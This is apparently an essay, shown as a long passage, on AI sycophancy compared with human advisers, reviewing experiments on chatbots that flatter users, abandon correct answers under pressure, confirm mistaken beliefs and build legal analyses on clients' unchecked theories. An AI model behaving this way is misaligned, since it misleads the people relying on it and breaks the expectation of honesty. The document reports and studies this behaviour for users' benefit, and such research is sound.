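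A better example is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, users had noticed that the model would endorse even a risky business idea. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Users can also rate advice about a business idea long before the business succeeds or fails.

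### Agreement or uncertainty?

The chatbots of 2023 backed down easily when users questioned their answers. When Sharma and colleagues replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most researchers still report a single "flip rate" of this kind, the share of answers a model changes under pressure.

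A low flip rate is not always good, because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly but be useless to someone who had found a real error. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, SycoBench-600, that tries to address this by scoring resistance to misleading pressure separately from acceptance of genuine corrections. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, points out that a scale on which zero is the best score cannot show when a model has become biased toward disagreeing with its users.

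Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They suggest a more neutral name, such as "agreeableness bias", for work that leaves this out. LaMontagne describes a project at MIT that separates "numerical" sycophancy, where the answer moves towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. The project has no results yet, but the distinction is useful because flattery around a correct answer does much less harm than a wrong answer in a neutral tone.

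A stronger objection is that a model may give way because it was unsure to begin with. A person who doubts their own answer reasonably listens to someone else's, and nobody calls that flattery. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this on seven models with questions about medicine, economics and business. They asked each question 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using

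H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a. H is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and one if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then let the model choose among four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked whether it wanted to switch.

| Share of answers switched | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answers varied | Average of seven models, same answer every time | Average of seven models, answers varied |
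|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched more often when their answers had varied, so uncertainty explains part of what earlier studies called sycophancy, but only a small part in these data. Excluding every question on which a model was uncertain lowers the average switching rate for diagnosis from 31.3% to 29.0%. Guo and colleagues also define certainty as giving the same answer every time, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer counts as certain.

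Developers need to know the cause so they can fix it, but it matters less to the tenant. If the answer changed because he suggested something, the new answer is based on his suggestion, whether the cause was flattery or uncertainty.

### Growing surer without getting nearer the truth

An AI can mislead someone without stating anything false, by choosing examples that fit what the person already believes. Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user who does not know how the AI chose the examples.

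Suppose that she has seen some evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one explanation, h\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h\* and reply with an example from the real world. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example d₁ drawn from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if h\* were true. She takes d₁ for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

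p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σₖ p(d₁ | k) p(k | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the explanations she considers. To find out where her beliefs go on average, we have to weight each possible result by how often the chatbot produces that example. It names d₁ with probability

Σₖ p(d₁ | k) p(k | d₀)

because she picks explanation k with probability p(k | d₀), and the chatbot then draws an example to fit it. This is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel. What remains, added up over all possible examples, is

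average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step works because the probabilities of all the examples under any one explanation add up to one. So on average, her belief in each explanation, including the true one, stays the same. But if she keeps naming h\* and receiving examples that fit it, her confidence in h\* rises towards certainty. If the examples had come from the real world, the same reasoning would have led her to the truth, provided she had considered the true explanation.

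Suppose a hidden rule has produced the numbers 2-4-6. A user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "rising by two" or "any three even numbers", and the second is correct. Suppose also that a triple such as 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. She proposes "rising by two", and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, then 14-16-18. Each triple multiplies her odds in favor of "rising by two" by ten, from 1 to 1 up to 1,000 to 1, and she becomes 99.9% sure of the wrong rule.

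If a hundred people start out equally undecided, about half will propose each rule. After a few rounds, nearly all of them will be almost certain, and about half will still be wrong. They misjudge where the triples came from. A chatbot that picks triples to fit the user's guess would have offered 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so seeing that triple should not have changed the user's odds.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the same rule about even numbers by talking to GPT-5.1. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then got another sequence from the chatbot. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

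| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Instructions to praise the user | 11.8% | – |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule about as rarely as people using the version that the researchers had told to confirm their guesses. People shown random examples found it about five times as often as those using ordinary GPT-5.1, a statistically clear difference. More people dropped out of the random group before the final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences), which could explain some of its lead but hardly all of it. People who saw contradicting sequences did not find the rule significantly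 more often than people who saw fitting ones, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

Most people in the random group failed too, but they lost confidence. That helps someone deciding whether to act, because a person who knows they have not found the answer can keep looking.

Random examples may have worked better than contradicting ones because an example that contradicts one wrong rule can suggest another. For example, 2-8-14 disproves "rising by two" but fits "rising in equal steps". The researchers did not test this explanation. They also acknowledge that the puzzle is abstract and that participants had little at stake, so people may respond differently when they ask about their health or their marriage.

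### Mistaken beliefs and missing facts

Novices using a chatbot for practical work may not notice that it is going along with their mistakes. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a different chatbot for each program. Both ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers built one to support a student's misconceptions and the other to correct them.

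Students did significantly worse with the agreeing chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. The researchers classed 47% of exchanges with it as unhelpful overreliance, compared with 3% for the correcting chatbot. Yet the students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

With only 24 participants, the true share who would notice nothing could be anywhere between about half and 85%. The experiment also can't show how much harm ordinary chatbots do, because both chatbots were artificial. The correcting chatbot had more information than an ordinary one would, since a separate model with the solutions identified each misconception and passed it on. The other was set up to agree with errors. The experiment does suggest that "watch out for flattery" is poor advice for novices, who need a way of asking that works even when they notice nothing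 wrong.

Clients who hold a mistaken belief when they seek legal advice often leave out facts too. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 461 Chinese and American court cases. For each case, legal experts wrote one account as the client might tell it and another based on what the court found. An AI model played the client, and the model under test played the lawyer, who could ask up to ten questions before writing a legal analysis. Other models then marked the analysis against both accounts. Legal experts checked a sample of these marks and agreed with 95.5% of them.

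GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, collected 84% of the relevant facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 36%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.56 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The ranking covers only AI models, so it does not show how a human lawyer would have done under the same rules.

In one case, a worker believed his employer had underpaid him. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but it addressed none of the legal points the experts had listed. It built its analysis on the worker's theory without first establishing whether his contract entitled him to the bonus. In another case, a client gave short, evasive answers about a published photograph. Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, filled the gaps with assumptions that helped the client, including that people could recognise the person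 in the photograph.

Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, and treat it as a warning sign when a model collects many facts but fails to reinterpret them as the court did. But a model that was simply weak at law would produce the same pattern, so the scores do not show how much of the problem comes from agreement. Either way, the client gets a professional-looking analysis of a story that nobody has checked.

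Models also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or said little. They did much better with clients who challenged the lawyer, nearly as well as with cooperative ones. This is a problem for novices, who often don't know which facts to offer and expect the adviser to ask. In the bromide case, ChatGPT did not ask the doctors why they wanted to replace chloride.

### A way of asking

The following procedure takes a few minutes, so it is best kept for questions where the user cannot check the answer and a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers have tested some of its steps directly, while the support for others is indirect.

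The first step is to ask a neutral question. People often fail to do this without realising it. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched the internet for phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and did not recognise the bias. To avoid hinting at the answer he hopes for, the tenant could write: "A tenant emailed notice on 3 March under the lease below. Does he owe rent for May?"

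*Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, is the main test of such wording. It tested 440 prompt variants on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. TechRadar reports a 24% difference in sycophancy between responses to opinions and responses to neutral questions, but does not make clear whether this means percentage points. The models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain and when they used phrases like "I believe". Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than instructing the model not to be sycophantic.

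Phrasing a request as a question is not enough, though. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 requests for advice about romantic relationships, with each problem phrased as a statement, a question, a command or a conditional. Grammar alone made no systematic difference to how sycophantic GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were. Wording that presupposed the user was right had more influence. The evidence is rough because their automatic scoring often disagreed with human scoring, but the conclusion makes sense. For example, "Why is my landlord wrong to charge me?" is a question, but it presupposes that the landlord is wrong.

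The second step is for users to keep their own view to themselves. In tests of seven model families, a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, according to Batista and Griffiths's summary of *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025). Such agreement is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose a user is 50% sure of her view, and the chatbot supports 95% of correct views and 64% of wrong ones. Its support multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.64, or about 1.5, so she should now be only 60% sure.

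Suppose instead that she does not mention her view. The chatbot gives the same answer 80% of the time when her view is right, and happens to make the same mistake 10% of the time when it is wrong. An answer that matches hers multiplies the odds that she is right by eight, so she can be 89% sure. Apart from the 64%, these figures are invented, but the general point holds. Keeping their view to themselves protects people from false reassurance and gives them good reason to accept a correct answer they might otherwise dismiss as flattery.

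One drawback of asking neutrally is that a chatbot cannot correct a misconception it has not seen. In Bo's experiment, the correcting chatbot helped students partly because they stated their beliefs. A user can get around this by asking neutrally first and then presenting her reasoning as someone else's, for example "A friend argues the following. Which steps are right and which are wrong?" Claiming expertise is unlikely to help. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that it had a negligible effect on agreement, while Guo and colleagues found that models gave way more often to users who seemed to be experts.

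As a third step, the tenant should still withhold his conclusion but supply the facts: the lease, the dates and the way he sent the notice, including anything that weakens his case. He should also state what he does not know, such as whether the landlord received the email, so that the chatbot is less likely to guess. Then he can ask which other facts could change the answer, and how. It may help to ask beforehand, in general terms, what a lawyer would need to know to decide whether a tenant still owes rent. The checklist can't be biased towards his version of events, because he hasn't given it yet.

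The reason to ask an AI what is missing is that the models in DLawBench did not ask many of the necessary questions unprompted. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether models do better when a client asks this. Even GPT-5.5 missed about two in five of the experts' questions, so any list it gives will probably be incomplete.

The fourth step is to ask for the strongest case against the answer. Batista and Griffiths's experiment offers some support for this. People who saw contradicting sequences found the rule more often than people who used the ordinary chatbot (14.1% against 5.9%), though the difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test. Random examples produced better results, which suggests also asking for a range of typical cases, including some that turned out differently. The tenant might ask for several situations in which someone in his position would owe the rent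 and several in which he would not.

Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check a chatbot's answer. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which such follow-up questions made models change their answers 46% of the time and lowered their performance by 17%. Evidence from the user can also mislead the chatbot. *SWAY* (2026) cites tests in which objections with a citation triggered sycophancy most effectively, so pasting in an article from a landlords' or tenants' association may shift the answer more than it should.

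A chatbot asked for objections to an answer will usually produce some even if the answer is right, so the objections alone are no reason to reject it. An objection is useful if it points to something the user can look up, such as a clause in the lease that requires notice by post.

The last step is to start a new conversation and ask the neutral question again. This removes any hints the user has given along the way, provided the chatbot does not carry over memories from earlier chats. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In Choi's experiment, both models were more likely to accept the user's assumptions and moral stance in their second reply than in their first, even though the user added only a short follow-up question. The experiment didn't test starting a new conversation, so it doesn't show how much that helps.

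Repeating the question in two or three new conversations also gives a rough version of Guo's test for uncertainty. If the answers differ, the chatbot is uncertain, even if each answer sounded confident. Answers that agree can still be wrong, as the film quiz model's consistent answers were on nearly every question. A second AI model may make the same error, so the user needs evidence from another kind of source to check whether a consistent answer is correct.

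## Whether a human expert is a safer adviser

A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake, so the tenant might take his lease to a lawyer instead. She knows the rules on notice and could lose her licence for serious misconduct. But she also wants clients to leave satisfied and come back, and he can't judge her answer any better than he could judge the chatbot's. Her training makes her more likely to know the right answer, but if it is unwelcome, whether she tells him depends partly on what she would lose by doing so.

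### Reputation, fees and the pull towards agreement

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows how newspapers that want a reputation for accuracy can end up slanting the news towards what their readers already believe. Readers who cannot check a story judge the newspaper partly by how plausible the story seems to them, and clients can judge an adviser in the same way.

Suppose a client thinks a business plan is 70% likely to be good. His adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a mediocre adviser, who is right 60% of the time. An expert will call the plan good 70% of the time. A mediocre adviser will call it good 54% of the time, which is 42% for good plans he judges correctly (0.7 × 0.6) plus 12% for bad plans he gets wrong (0.3 × 0.4). If the client takes what he hears at face value and never learns the truth, then

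P(expert, if the adviser says "good") = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.54) ≈ 56%

P(expert, if the adviser says "bad") = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.46) ≈ 39%

This can happen even if the client is not vain. He thinks the plan is probably good, so an adviser who calls it bad seems more likely to be mistaken. An expert who can see that the plan is bad therefore gets 17 points less credit for saying so than for agreeing.

Later feedback changes the incentive. If the adviser turns out to be wrong, she cannot be the expert. If she turns out to be right, the chance that she is the expert rises to 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%.

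| Client's belief that the adviser is an expert | Adviser says "good" | Adviser says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth never emerges | 56% | 39% |
| Plan proves good | 62.5% | 0% |
| Plan proves bad | 0% | 62.5% |

Let f be the chance that the truth emerges. For an expert who knows the plan is bad, honesty is better for her reputation when

62.5f + 39(1 − f) > 56(1 − f)

which holds once f is above about 21%. If the client starts out 90% sure of his plan instead of 70%, the threshold rises to about 40%. So the clients who most need correcting are also the ones an adviser risks most by correcting. The trade matters too. A plumber who misjudges a leak will hear about it within days, while a pension adviser may have retired before anyone can tell.

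Feedback does less to change what the mediocre adviser says. If he sees signs that the plan is bad, he should still think it about 61% likely to be good, because a judgement that is right 60% of the time cannot outweigh a starting belief of 70%. Agreeing is therefore his honest best guess, but if he says only "good", the client won't hear about warning signs they might have wanted to look into.

The example leaves out conscience and money, and a client who expected flattery would give the adviser less credit for saying "good". But it does show that an adviser can benefit from agreeing with a client even when the client only wants a competent adviser.

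Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found a similar incentive inside firms. When managers judge workers by their own impressions, workers gain by agreeing with the manager, and a firm may do better to give up performance pay than to lose honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A private client is in the manager's position, since he compares the advice with his own hunch and then decides whether to hire the adviser again. But he rarely writes the contract, so he mostly can't use Ewerhart and Schmitz's solution.

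An adviser may pander even when she wants the client to have the best option. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the client's preferences among the projects on offer but puts no value on what the client would gain by turning them all down. Suppose an architect thinks a loft conversion would suit a family better than an extension, but the family finds lofts unappealing and might give up on building if she recommended one. She recommends the extension because she would rather build that than nothing, and the family may end up with the worse project.

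Commissions and the hope of repeat business give advisers a more direct reason to bias their advice. Fear of complaints can make them either more or less willing to intervene. A doctor may prescribe antibiotics to avoid an angry review or a lawsuit over a missed infection, while a surgeon may refuse to perform a risky operation that a patient wants, for fear of a complaint if it goes wrong.

### Actors, auditors and case files

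In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) studied what financial advisers tell ordinary clients by sending trained auditors to pose as clients in almost 300 visits in the Boston area. The auditors presented different portfolios. One reflected a strategy of buying whatever had recently gone up, a mistake that earns advisers fees. Others, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees, went against the advisers' interests.

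Advisers encouraged auditors to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the auditor already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. They recommended active funds in about half the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten. Someone who only wanted to please would have praised the index funds as well, so these advisers were agreeing with clients when it was profitable. In testimony to Congress, Schoar added that poorly informed clients make it hard for honest advisers to compete, because less scrupulous ones can attract those clients with exaggerated claims.

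Financial advisers who give poor advice may believe it themselves. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records for several thousand Canadian advisers and their clients, including the advisers' personal investments. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive active funds for themselves, and after fees their own portfolios did about as badly as their clients'. They might have done this so that they could tell clients they owned the same funds, but they kept investing the same way after they left the industry and had no clients to persuade.

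Many of these advisers apparently believed what they told people. Commissions may still be to blame, since a firm that depends on fees has good reason to hire and train people who believe in expensive funds. But banning commissions or paying advisers by the hour only removes a motive to mislead, and a client who relies on such a rule may still get the same bad advice from an adviser who believes it.

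Doctors' responses to patients' requests are closer to sycophancy in a chatbot. In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kravitz and colleagues (2005) sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 American primary care doctors who had agreed in advance to take part. Some actors described symptoms of major depression, and others described an adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event, for which an antidepressant is of doubtful use. The researchers randomly assigned the actors to ask for the antidepressant Paxil by name, ask about medication without naming a drug, or ask for nothing.

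| Actor's request | Doctor prescribed an antidepressant: major depression | Doctor prescribed an antidepressant: adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

Both kinds of request led doctors to prescribe far more often, but they affected discrimination differently. Treat a prescription for major depression as a hit and one for adjustment disorder as a false alarm. Then d′, the measure of discrimination from the first section, is about 0.8 with no request, about 1.0 with a general request, and roughly zero when the actor named the brand. The doctors who heard "Paxil" were as likely to prescribe it for the condition that hardly called for it as for the one that did. (The calculation is rough, because an antidepressant is only one acceptable treatment for depression and a doctor could defend some of the other prescriptions.)

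Asking also made neglect less likely. Among actors portraying major depression, 56% of those who asked for nothing received at least minimally acceptable care, such as a drug, a referral or an early follow-up, compared with 98% of those who made a general request and 90% of those who asked for Paxil. A doctor who ignored every request would have avoided some needless prescriptions but left more depressed patients without help. So a patient probably does best to say clearly that something is wrong and that they would consider medicine, and to leave the choice of drug to the doctor.

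Experts can also lean towards whoever hired them without being asked to. Murrie and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores. The gap was larger on the scale that relied more on the expert's judgement, where it reached 0.85 standard deviations in one case. Because both groups scored the same files, differences between offenders cannot explain the gap. Not every expert showed the bias, and the experiment could not show whether those who did were aware of it.

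### Do AI models agree more than people do?

These studies show that experts bend, but they did not test an AI on the same task, so they cannot show whether experts bend more or less than chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of AI models with humans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models requests for personal advice and measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so "49% more often than humans".

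The 49% figure almost certainly means percentage points. On 3,027 general questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases and people in none. A relative increase of 49% can't describe that gap, because 49% more than zero is still zero. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

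The human rate on the forum posts was zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The sample included no posts where the poster was in the right, so the test also cannot distinguish a lenient model from one that is bad at judging quarrels. For example, a model that guessed at random would have scored 50%.

In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the main measure leaves out replies that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication. For the typical model, the measure therefore covered replies to only 885 of the 3,027 general questions and about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Across all replies, models openly endorsed roughly one in ten harmful statements. The researchers also report that the gap between models and people persisted under other ways of counting. They tested the models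 between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

Critics have focused on the human answers used in the comparison, which came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Reddit users tend to argue, and someone who asks a friend or a paid adviser may well get a gentler answer than strangers would give. Cheng and colleagues checked their result on the forum posts against the judgements of online crowdworkers, and it held up. But crowdworkers are also strangers, and unlike paid advisers, they don't risk losing a client.

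One of the study's experiments tested whether flattery affects people differently when they think it comes from a person rather than an AI. The 801 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where a crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. People who read the flattering version considered themselves about 43% more in the right and were about 21% less willing to make amends. Being told that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to either effect, though participants trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it.

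Someone who switches from an AI to a human adviser can still be flattered. If humans are safer advisers on a quarrel, it must be because they flatter less often or know something the AI doesn't.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other. But the researchers had told the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, and nobody knew who had been at fault. The result shows how far a chatbot's stance can move people, but gives little indication of how they would have felt after fair advice. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants described both versions as objective equally often. In the same article, Cheng advises people not to use AI as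 a substitute for other people in such matters. This is cautious, but it assumes that the people they ask would be franker.

### Matched advisers in a live chat

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. Before a lottery for £97, participants decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5 or another participant, while others had no discussion. The human and AI advisers had similar instructions, and the researchers truthfully told everyone which kind of adviser they had. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

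| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |

The AI agreed far more often, even without Reddit as the baseline. But neither the human advisers nor the AI openly challenged the person's plan in more than 3% of conversations. About half the human advisers neither affirmed the plan nor opposed it, and they wrote an eighth as much as the AI, so part of the gap in agreement may reflect how little they said. The measure also counts implicit affirmation, such as helping with a plan without questioning it, and an adviser who writes 525 words has more chances to do that.

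The donations did not differ significantly between the groups, but Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate. People with an AI adviser gave £4.6 less than people with none, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true difference anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more. For people with an AI adviser compared with a human one, the range is about £8 less to £3 more. People also gave close to the amount they had named before the chat, so any adviser may have had little room to change their donations.

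When the researchers put the donation decision to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with clients, it suggested giving about £37 on average, much the same as the human advisers did. Maier and colleagues think the AI came down to that figure by accommodating the clients, while the human advisers started there because they came from the same population as the clients.

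How much to give to charity has no correct answer, so nobody can say that an adviser who affirmed £20 was wrong to do so, and the study cannot show how much of the agreement was sycophancy. What participants thought of their advisers is clearer. They rated the AI as more sycophantic, and also as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the humans. (About a third of those talking to a person did not believe it was one, though leaving them out changed little.)

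Above all, the human advisers were lay people from an online panel, with no qualifications in the subject. They lacked an expert's knowledge, but they also lacked an expert's reasons to please the client, because they had no fee that depended on the decision and did not expect to see the client again. It is hard to guess which difference would matter more.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), people who give advice for a living, including teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, judged advice on self-discipline without knowing its source. They preferred answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular replies on Reddit. This suggests that the best reply from a crowd sets a fairly low standard. It does not show how the professionals' own advice would have compared.

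None of the studies by Cheng, Maier and Kumar compares an AI with qualified experts who are advising a client. A test that did would use questions with known answers and send clients with mistaken beliefs to both. It would pay the experts their usual fee and compare how often each adviser corrected the mistake. It would also need clients with correct beliefs, to detect advisers who contradict everyone. Until someone runs such a test, both the claim that experts are less sycophantic than AI and the opposite claim are plausible but unproven.

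### What a licence and an examination are worth

The stronger argument for a human expert rests on safeguards that do not depend on her being less agreeable.

A licence excludes people who never learned the subject, which helps a novice who could not have spotted them. Licensing may also reduce the credit an adviser loses by being honest. In the business plan example, suppose licensing raises the share of experts from 50% to 80%. An adviser who says "bad" then gets about 12 points less credit than one who says "good", instead of 17, because the client has better reason to believe her. But a licence certifies the person rather than the particular answer, and the doctors who prescribed Paxil on request were all licensed.

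Liability gives an expert a reason to avoid bad advice, and may compensate the client for part of the damage. But the client has to find out that the advice was wrong, prove it and afford the claim. Finding out is the hardest step when nobody can judge the service even afterwards. Liability also protects patients better against too little treatment than too much, since a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation has no obvious reason to complain. Chatbot users often have less legal recourse because of terms of use like OpenAI's.

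A human expert's main advantage is often that they can examine the problem in person and find facts the client didn't know to mention. In the bromide case, the patient blamed his neighbour, and it took a blood test to point the doctors towards the real cause. A surveyor can lift a floorboard, and a lawyer can ask to see the whole lease when the client has quoted only one clause. A chatbot can read a lease that someone uploads, so its disadvantage is smaller where the evidence is on paper.

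Privacy also matters. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people often flatter each other in front of witnesses, while a chatbot usually agrees with someone who is alone. A client can bring a sceptical friend to a meeting with an expert. He can also show the friend a chat, but nothing about the conversation prompts him to.

Cost and access count against using a human expert. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tenant would be right half the time on his own, an AI 80% of the time and a lawyer 95% of the time. A mistake costs him $1,000, and the lawyer charges $200.

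| | Expected loss from mistakes | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| AI | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Lawyer | $50 | $200 | $250 |

He does slightly better with the AI. Let L be the cost of a mistake, pₕ how often the human expert is right and pₐ how often the AI is. The expert is worth her fee when

(pₕ − pₐ) × L > fee

The lawyer is worth her $200 fee here only if a mistake would cost more than about $1,330. A mistake in a dispute over a month's rent would cost less than that, and one in an eviction case far more. Anything that makes the expert less reliable raises the threshold. If commissions or the wish to please reduced the lawyer's reliability to 85%, she would be worth $200 only if a mistake would cost more than $4,000.

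The same calculation shows why comparing AI only with experts can mislead. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, or who faces a three-month wait for a specialist, is choosing between the AI and no adviser. In this example the AI saves him $300. It would make him worse off only if it were right less often than he is alone, or if it gave him the confidence to do something drastic he would not otherwise have done, as probably happened with the sodium bromide. When waiting is safe and a mistake would be serious, going without advice for a while can be the best of the three options.

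Consulting both a chatbot and a doctor also carries a risk. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis and asks for the matching drug is doing much the same as the actor who named Paxil in the trial, and may sway the doctor in the same way. This is an inference, since nobody in that trial used AI. If it is right, the patient could use the chatbot to prepare a timeline and a list of symptoms, give those to the doctor first, and mention the chatbot's conclusion only after the doctor has given her own.

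### Questions for either adviser

Asking neutrally helps with people as well as chatbots, but it removes only the pressure to agree with the client. A financial adviser who earns commission on active funds will want to sell those funds regardless of the client's opinion. The questions below address the pressures that remain.

- **"What happens if I do nothing, or wait a month?"** The architect in the earlier example had no reason to raise this, since she earned nothing unless the family built something. Chatbots have no building contract to win, but they do tend to answer the question they get, so someone who asks which extension to build may never hear the case for not building.

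- **"What do you earn if I follow this advice, and what if I don't?"** An expert can answer in a sentence, and reluctance to do so is informative. A chatbot may not know how its developer makes money, so the user should look for advertising or sales links in the product itself. A satisfactory answer rules out one motive and leaves sincere error untouched.

- **"When will we know whether this was right, and what will we see?"** In the reputation example, a moderate chance of discovery was enough to make honesty pay. A client can raise that chance by writing down the prediction and saying that he will come back with the result. This will not put the same pressure on a chatbot, but he will at least have a date on which to judge its advice.

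- **"What have you not seen that could change your answer?"** A good expert may ask for a document or a test. If a chatbot replies that it would need a physical examination, the user has a reason to pay for one.

- **"Will you put that in writing, and who is responsible if it is wrong?"** With an expert, this establishes what she actually advised, which matters in any later complaint. A chatbot's answer is in writing already, and the useful part is finding out that perhaps nobody is responsible for it.

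For a large decision, it is worth paying for a second opinion from someone who would not be hired to do any work they recommend, such as a surveyor who does no repairs. The client should not tell the surveyor what the first adviser said or which answer the client hopes for. The experts in Murrie's study leaned towards whichever side they thought had hired them, so it may also help if the surveyor does not know whether the buyer or the seller is paying, though this is seldom practical.

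Asking an adviser "Would you do this yourself?" is a less reliable test than many people think. The Canadian advisers could have answered yes and shown clients their own accounts as proof. A chatbot's yes would be even weaker evidence, because it has no money of its own to invest.

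## Checking an answer in a field you do not know

Novices can often check parts of an answer that they cannot judge as a whole. The tenant does not know housing law, but he can read a lease, count the days to a deadline and ask his landlord a question. The procedure below helps him identify which parts of a chatbot's answer his decision depends on and whether he can check them himself. It rests mostly on reasoning, because the relevant experiments tested single steps, not the whole procedure.

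### Breaking the answer into claims

Suppose that today is 10 March. The tenant emailed notice on 3 March, and a chatbot has told him, in reply to a neutral question, that he will owe no rent for May. According to the answer, his lease requires one full calendar month's notice, an email counts as notice, and the tenancy therefore ends on 30 April. (The lease is fictional, and the law on notice differs from place to place.)

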